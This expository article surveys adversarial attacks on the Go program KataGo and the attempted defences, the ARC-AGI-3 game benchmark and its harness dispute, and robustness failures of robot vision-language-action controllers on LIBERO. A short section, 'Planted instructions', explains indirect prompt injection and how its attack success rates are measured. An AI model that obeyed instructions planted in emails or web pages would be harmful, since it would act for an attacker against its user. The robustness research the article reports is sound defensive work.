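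Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, went looking for such an opponent. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but they did not use its internal weights. They trained the adversary as follows:

1. Start with a random network, which encourages exploration instead of producing a slightly stronger KataGo.
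2. Play it against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

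The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and found a much more serious attack. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

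The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer as players of a game like Go become more skilled.

### The ring

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

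The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, since the captured stones would leave empty points behind. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the ring.

Suppose the ring has six liberties and KataGo needs two moves to capture the group inside. KataGo can safely ignore the first three attacking moves. After the fourth, the ring has two liberties left and KataGo must start capturing. If it plays elsewhere once more, the adversary reduces the ring to one liberty and wins the race by a single move. Real positions are more complicated, but *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that amateurs can make the right decision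 virtually every time.

The attack builds slowly. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary mostly played near the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre. At move 74 it began to encircle KataGo's group using stones that had looked dead, and completing the circle took more than 100 more moves. In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture.

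Wu thinks KataGo loses because it learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups that branch like a tree but fails on groups that loop back on themselves. This could happen if the network passes a count from stone to stone, because in a loop the count would return to stones it had already passed. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a sceptic objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because KataGo handles such problems well until a large loop appears.

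Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The network's internal signals were fairly similar up to its 25th layer, but a few differed sharply in the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed those signals, which suggests they are involved in the mistake but doesn't explain how the network miscounts.

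### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs.

People adapted the attack much better. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, as an amateur. He learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer assistance. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

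When the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, played an official match against KataGo in 2026, he *received* two extra stones and a time advantage to make the contest roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Pelrine had faced an older KataGo, but the difference in handicaps shows that the program's ordinary playing strength is a poor guide to how it handles the ring.

Since people can learn the attack and use it on several programs, it can't depend on an accident in one network's weights, as some adversarial images do. The attack can also succeed despite some mistakes. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises human players to start filling the program's liberties even if the race looks hopeless, because the program will often reply with a slack move elsewhere. More search makes the attack harder for people; according to the researchers' website, it then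 requires increasing precision.

### Three defences

Wu changed KataGo's training in December 2022 so that 0.08% of its self-play games started in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against patched versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

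Tseng and colleagues tested whether more thorough defences would withstand attack. They wanted a program that would not make mistakes a human could easily correct, and that no adversary trained with little compute could reliably beat.

**Hand-made positions.** They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more examples of cyclic positions, including some found by online players. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another adversary won 75% against the May 2024 network by creating larger, oblong rings. Training that adversary from an earlier one took about 290 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training.

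The researchers then alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo soon won over 95% of games against each adversary it had trained on, but the final adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

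An adversary from outside this sequence also beat the final KataGo with a different cyclic attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary left many of its own stones open to immediate capture and got KataGo to build rings out of normally strong shapes. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had some effect. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

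KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this made it learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained against it still won 78% of the time, and the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at a lower search setting. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although a larger transformer or another design might still avoid the problem.

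| KataGo version or other program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Undefended, 2022 | original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
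| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | new cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | final round's cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | final round's cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | separate cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

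The compute figures come from Tseng and colleagues and include the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. Wang and colleagues had put the original attack at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's 467% overstates the strength of its defence, because the program had trained for only 563 GPU-days and adapting the original adversary to beat it took about 410 GPU-days of further training.

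KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Those improvements do not settle whether the new networks can handle rings. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and the strongest versions before it had also improved on their predecessors at ordinary Go.

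### Why the defences failed

One of the two gaps Tseng and colleagues identify is that defences don't generalize efficiently. A person who has learned to capture the group inside a ring can do so whether the ring is round or oblong, but KataGo could master one kind of ring and fail on another.

The other gap is a lack of diversity in training. In self-play, a program faces only one opponent, which has the same strength and habits as the program itself. The nine rounds added new opponents, but slowly, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues propose faster attack methods and training against a whole population of strategies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that might help. It searches for situations where a game-playing agent fails, without first training an adversary. The nine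 rounds lacked a way to find varied failures with little computation, though a failure in one position does not by itself provide a strategy that wins from the start of a game.

### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour robustness. The rules are fixed, an opponent has at most a few hundred legal moves, and playing well does not inherently conflict with being hard to beat, since a perfect strategy achieves both. They argue that if robustness fails in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended real-world work.

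This argument assumes that simple rules make the possible positions easy to cover in training. KataGo trains on positions that arise when two strong copies of it play each other, which are a tiny and unusual fraction of what the rules allow. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that large rings are rare in self-play and vary enormously in size, in the state of the group inside, and in how many liberties each group has, among other things. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough, so it lacks the data to learn even some cases that people consider simple. An adversary stops searching once it has found one or two of these weaknesses.

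On Wu's account, the cyclic attack is also a transfer failure, because the adversary leads the game into positions that are rare in the training data. Their rarity explains how the weakness arose, but it is harder to explain why the weakness survived more than a year of training on rings. However, the added games were only a few tenths of a per cent of the total, and each adversary in the nine rounds exposed KataGo to a narrow range of rings. We can't tell from the experiments whether a large and varied collection would have been enough to remove the weakness.

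The "gift" attack in the table looks more like a shortcut. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life. Wu noted that the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. When he changed the version of the repetition rule in the network's input, the network's predictions for these positions did not change. It had apparently learned to rely on the shape and ignore a rule that almost never matters. Search corrects this mistake more easily than the one involving the ring because its consequences are only two or three moves away.

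Go is therefore an easy case in its rules and incentives, but not in its variety of situations. The Go result is strong evidence that a program with very high average skill can still be beaten in a way that opponents can repeat at will. It is weaker evidence that programs must do worse on every messier task, because a task with loose rules may still have fewer important situations to learn.

### Exploitable by default

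FAR.AI, a nonprofit where several of the Go researchers work, argues more broadly in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine-learning systems are "exploitable by default". Its best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every current system that does a non-trivial task. It cited attacks on image classifiers, language models and robot policies as well as Go programs, and knew of no such system that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

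FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. The figures are subjective estimates that predate the three defences.

The Go results may reflect a particular way of training, since KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned through similar self-play. Other methods aim more directly at strategies that are hard to exploit. They have produced programs that beat professional poker players, and they have scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Wang and colleagues call these methods promising, but KataGo also had a good record against ordinary opponents. Testing whether such a program is hard to exploit would require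 training a dedicated adversary against it.

Another reply is that these failures are just incompetence, which will disappear as systems improve. FAR.AI takes this possibility seriously and notes that KataGo has trouble with positions that need careful counting. KataGo became more skilled between 2022 and 2024 and still had the weakness, but its versions from that period all learned Go in much the same way. A system with a more general understanding of counting or connected shapes might not have the weakness.

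The most practical objection is that most software is exploitable, yet people still rely on it when attacks are difficult enough. The defences did increase the compute needed to beat KataGo, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make an attack computationally infeasible. So far, attacks have needed little compute compared with training KataGo, except against the briefly trained transformer.

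The experiments also gave the attacker a major advantage, because KataGo did not change while the adversary trained against it. A program that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any attack that doesn't adapt. They suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. Such a defence would have to work quickly against someone like Pelrine, who learned the ring from old games and used it against programs he had not trained against.

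## AI models in unfamiliar puzzle games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on games they have never seen, without telling them the rules or what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The best model scored 0.50% at launch. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the test software handled the model's memory of the game.

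### What the player sees and does

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, though few games need all of these. The game shows the result and waits for the next move. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall or block each other. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

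The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player knows only which inputs are available and that the goal is to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an attempt in which Astra could write and run code. The model first worked out how to move and wrote a program to solve mazes. It then added rules for combat, a program to predict the patrols, and another to compare those predictions with what happened on the grid. People have to learn the same things without such tools. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished all nine levels, and the other four got no further than the fourth level.

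### Why most of the games are hidden

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 hidden games and keeps another 55 for its competition. Chollet's two earlier tests, which used static puzzles, also had hidden sets, but these closely resembled the public puzzles, so a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train a model on the solutions. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, perhaps unintentionally. In its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which was not in the prompt.

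The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. The designers also compare games with each other. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Scoring against people

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

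$$S=\min\big(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\big).$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count as actions.

Later levels count more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. An overall score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model won 30% of its games.

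ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen before, usually with about ten people per game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game. Most people could not finish all of them. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were complete solutions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%, so a model that scores 100% is well above the average tester.

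### From under 1% to nearly 100%

ARC-AGI-3 initially used the second-best human player as its baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the median player because a single lucky run could make the standard too strict. Under the new rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the launch models with 0.50%.

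ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. By 20 November, it listed five models above 97%. Its table doesn't state the test conditions, which matter a great deal. A news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives separate scores for the later models.

| Model | Date, 2026 | Score on ARC Prize's common set-up (Standard harness) | Score with the developer's own memory features (Provider Adapter) |
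|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal is the only source for the last three models' Standard scores. His adapter scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match ARC Prize's table, which makes his other scores more credible. The score for Fable 5.2 in ARC Prize's table is listed here as an adapter score because the model's Standard score is much lower, but this is an inference.

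### The harness dispute

A language model can play a game only through a harness, the software that sends it each new grid and passes its chosen move back. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness also controls the model's memory, provides tools and organises its planning, and that ARC-AGI-3 leaves these choices open.

ARC Prize had a good reason to keep its own harness simple. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had put some of their own understanding of the games into the software, and that understanding did not transfer to bp35.

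OpenAI objected to how the official harness handled the model's memory. In July 2026, its staff found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids. Some levels take people about 50 actions, so the model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

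OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and one with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning state and compacts long conversations.

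With Astra set to its maximum reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and made the run cheaper. The best adapter score, 99.9%, came at a lower reasoning setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. A model with this setting should have little reasoning to retain, so better access to its past moves may matter more than retained reasoning, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

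ARC Prize and OpenAI still draw different conclusions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it treats scores on that harness as the fair comparison between companies. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use, and its announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9%, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Many news stories then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

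The adapter score is probably more informative about transfer, because the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and any robot built on such a model would also have some form of memory. The Standard score is more a measure of how well a model manages when it has to write down everything it will need later.

### How much transfer this shows

Astra's result is strong evidence of transfer to new tasks. The games were hidden, the adapter was not built for them, and the model learned quickly. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

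The games were less new to the developers, who had known the format for months. The Decoder raised this concern about Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones, though nobody has shown that it did. Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. If Opus 5 was trained that way, part of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 is what Chollet calls buying skill with data, and the same suspicion applies to later models until someone runs a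 similar check on them.

It's also unclear what the low March scores measured. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from difficulty with spatial reasoning over a grid delivered as text, rather than weakness at discovering rules. The comparison is crude, as *DiG-bench* acknowledges, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. ARC Prize argues that perception was not the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 could nearly master the game tr87 with the right harness. But that harness let the model analyse its past grids with code, which could have made up for poor spatial reasoning.

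### What the games leave out

A household robot in a new kitchen also has to discover how things work. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current models can do much of this reasoning. Its designers removed most of the other difficulties.

ARC-AGI-3 games have no contact forces. Pressing a key always moves an object in the same way, whereas a robot gripping a wet glass must judge how hard to squeeze, and the right force depends on friction it can't see. The model also receives every cell of the grid exactly. A robot's camera image can have glare or blur, or show a mug with its handle hidden, so the robot may plan well but from a wrong description of the scene.

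The games are turn-based, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, whereas a robot holding a slipping glass has to react immediately. The score doesn't account for time or money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game.

Finally, mistakes are easy to reverse. Many games offer an undo button, and a player who loses can restart the level. A model can therefore explore efficiently by deliberately trying a bad move to see what happens, which is a poor strategy when a mistake causes permanent damage. ARC Prize says that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

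### Planted instructions

ARC-AGI-3 does not test adversarial robustness. The designers fix each game in advance, and the patrols in tu93 follow set rules instead of searching for the player's weaknesses. The games also contain no language, so they can't test how a model responds to instructions in a stranger's text. A model that reads email or web pages for a user may encounter such instructions, because an attacker can plant them there. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wanted.

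Such a rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a single attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is then

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

An evaluator could report either 1% or 63% for the same model. The rate also depends on whether the attackers adapt to the model and on which safeguards are switched on.

These rates aren't directly comparable with game scores, because an ARC-AGI-3 score is an average over a fixed set of games, whereas an attack success rate over many attempts comes closer to the worst-case error $R_{\text{adv}}$. The rise from 0.50% to nearly 100% could have happened whether resistance to planted instructions improved, stayed the same or got worse. The earlier cases give little reason to assume it improved. The image classifier CARD-Deck coped with shifted pictures but not with attacks,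 and KataGo became stronger without losing its weakness to rings.

To find out whether the two abilities rose together, evaluators would have to attack each model in the table above with the same number of attempts and the same freedom to adapt their attacks. They would also have to keep the harness the same, because memory that helps a model retain the rules of a game might also help it retain an attacker's instruction.

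## Robot controllers when a familiar test scene is altered

A robot controller, unlike a model playing ARC-AGI-3, has to find objects in camera images and move an arm to them. By 2025, the best controllers completed more than 95% of the tasks in LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test of these skills. When two research teams then altered LIBERO's scenes, many of these controllers failed most of the altered tasks.

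### What LIBERO measures

LIBERO simulates a robot arm that handles household objects. Its four standard suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) contain 40 tasks in total, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and placing it in a basket. Developers train a model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it, typically in 500 trials per suite, with no credit for partial completion.

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists average LIBERO success rates of 76.5% for OpenVLA, 94.2% for π0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA. Nearly every developer reported a LIBERO score, and a high score looked like competence because the tasks seem to require recognising objects, following an instruction and controlling an arm.

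A model can score well without doing all three. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks repeat its training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. LIBERO therefore estimates $R_P$, the error on the training distribution, and a model that has learned one reliable reach per scene can get a nearly perfect score.

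### From camera images to movements

Most of these controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA does this in a loop:

1. Two image networks convert the camera picture into lists of numbers, and a small network translates these into the form that a language model uses for words.
2. The language model processes the picture together with the instruction.
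3. It produces seven numbers. Three move the hand, three rotate it and one controls the gripper.
4. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture and the loop starts again.

A language model can only output items from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a robot command into 256 steps and reassigns the 256 rarest vocabulary items to represent them. If the range for one direction is 10 cm, each step is about 0.4 mm.

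OpenVLA-OFT instead predicts a "chunk" of several successive movements at once, as ordinary numbers, and its standard version adds a camera on the robot's wrist. π0 also produces chunks, but by gradually removing noise. In training, engineers mix a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$A^\tau=(1-\tau)A+\tau\varepsilon.$$

The network learns to predict $\varepsilon-A$, the direction from the demonstration to the noise, given the mixture, the images and the instruction. At run time, it starts from pure noise at $\tau=1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction until $\tau=0$, producing a chunk of actions the robot can execute.

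All three models learn by imitation. OpenVLA's developers pretrained it on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories, and for LIBERO they fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the test tasks. This training rewards the model for matching the demonstrator's movements, whatever part of the input it uses to do so. If the soup is always in the same place, a model that always reaches towards that place does as well as one that looks for the soup.

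### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks:

- **Camera:** they moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Starting pose:** they changed the angles of the arm's joints at the start.
- **Instruction:** they reworded it, for instance by describing an object instead of naming it.
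- **Light:** they varied its colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- **Background:** they replaced the textures of walls and tables.
- **Image noise:** they added blur, fog or distortion.
- **Layout:** they added unfamiliar objects or moved the target.

The researchers generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or nearly all of their baseline models solved, and kept 10,030. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of such changes, but probably not by much. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks with camera changes in the preliminary tests and 56.4% in the final set.

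Changes to the camera and the starting pose lowered scores the most. In the preliminary tests, π0 fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose. UniVLA, another VLA, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with a changed camera. The paper's headline result, a fall from 95% to below 30%, comes from these changes. OpenVLA-OFT did better, scoring 59.7% with a changed camera and 37.2% with a changed starting pose. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a 2-degree turn but not for a camera twice as far away.

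A model's score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. UniVLA scored higher than π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on the original tasks (95.2% versus 85.5%) but lower on the altered ones (42.9% versus 61.6%). For image classifiers, by contrast, accuracy on ordinary test photographs predicted accuracy on new ones almost perfectly.

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm to most models, but this might not show good language understanding, because Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT often ignored its instructions. When they gave it a blank instruction, its success rate barely changed on the Object suite and dropped sharply only on the Long suite, where tasks have several steps. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually still picked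 up the original object. The scene alone had been enough to identify the task in training, so the model could succeed without learning to use the instruction.

### Memorized movements

Zhou and colleagues found more direct signs that models had memorized movements. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. A meaningless instruction such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real one.

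OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target was moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position. π0.5, a successor to π0 trained on more varied data, could still succeed up to about 0.4 units. In the Goal suite, it completed 38% of tasks with moved objects, while the other two completed none.

Models also struggled to combine tasks they had already learned. One model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

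The models do use their cameras, since success fell nearly to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every image. More plausibly, a model uses the images to recognise a familiar scene and how far the task has progressed, then produces the movement that went with them in training. This would also explain why several models in LIBERO-Plus coped well with extra objects on the table but much less well when the target itself moved. It is the same kind of shortcut as Controller A's pan, with a place standing in for an object.

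Real robots can fail in a similar way. For *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. It did both almost perfectly but failed when asked to rotate the banana. They attribute the failure to the design of the part that produces movements, which processes images, words and the arm's position as a single sequence. With only a few demonstrations, such a model tends to tie each skill to the object it was shown with. They argue that more data and larger models alone are not a practical solution. Their own model receives the object's location and the skill as separate inputs and could reliably apply a skill to the other object.

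### Why moving the camera can do more harm than dimming the light

Suppose the target is at position $p$ on the table and the robot's hand is at $h$. The hand has to move by $p-h$. The camera shows the target at image position $u=C(p)$, where $C$ depends on the camera's position and direction. If the camera never moves during training, the policy can learn a fixed rule, $C^{-1}$, for converting image positions to table positions.

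When someone moves the camera, the target appears at $C'(p)$ instead. A policy that still applies the old rule will miss the target by

$$C^{-1}\big(C'(p)\big)-p.$$

If a camera one metre from a soup can turns by 5 degrees, the can appears to move about 9 cm, more than its own width. The policy may still recognise the can but reach for the wrong place.

Dimmer light leaves the can in the same place in the image, so the old rule still works if the policy can recognise the can. Light changes therefore hurt mainly when they interfere with recognition, but the damage can be severe. The score of OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed.

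A new starting pose can make the policy fail for a different reason. If the hand always started at $h_0$ in training, the policy can learn the movement $p-h_0$ without checking where the hand is. If the hand then starts at $h$, the same movement misses $p$ by $h-h_0$.

A wrist camera helps when the lighting or the outside camera changes. Its image depends mainly on where the target is relative to the hand, which is the information the policy needs, and moving the outside camera does not affect that image. When the outside camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks when the outside view was black.

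Most policies describe movements in fixed room coordinates, so reaching for a handle produces different numbers whenever the handle faces another way. To address this, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, changed only the part of the network that produces movements. Their policy first predicts a rotation, describes the movement in the rotated coordinates and then converts it back. It scored 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose, compared with OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% and 37.2% in the preliminary tests. The starting-pose score improved most, as one would expect if fixed coordinates were part of the problem.

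### The repairs of 2026

Later models did much better on the full set of 10,030 tasks. All figures in the table are success rates in per cent.

| Kind of change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | SimpleMemVLA | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
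| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| Overall | 15.6 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 (as reported) |

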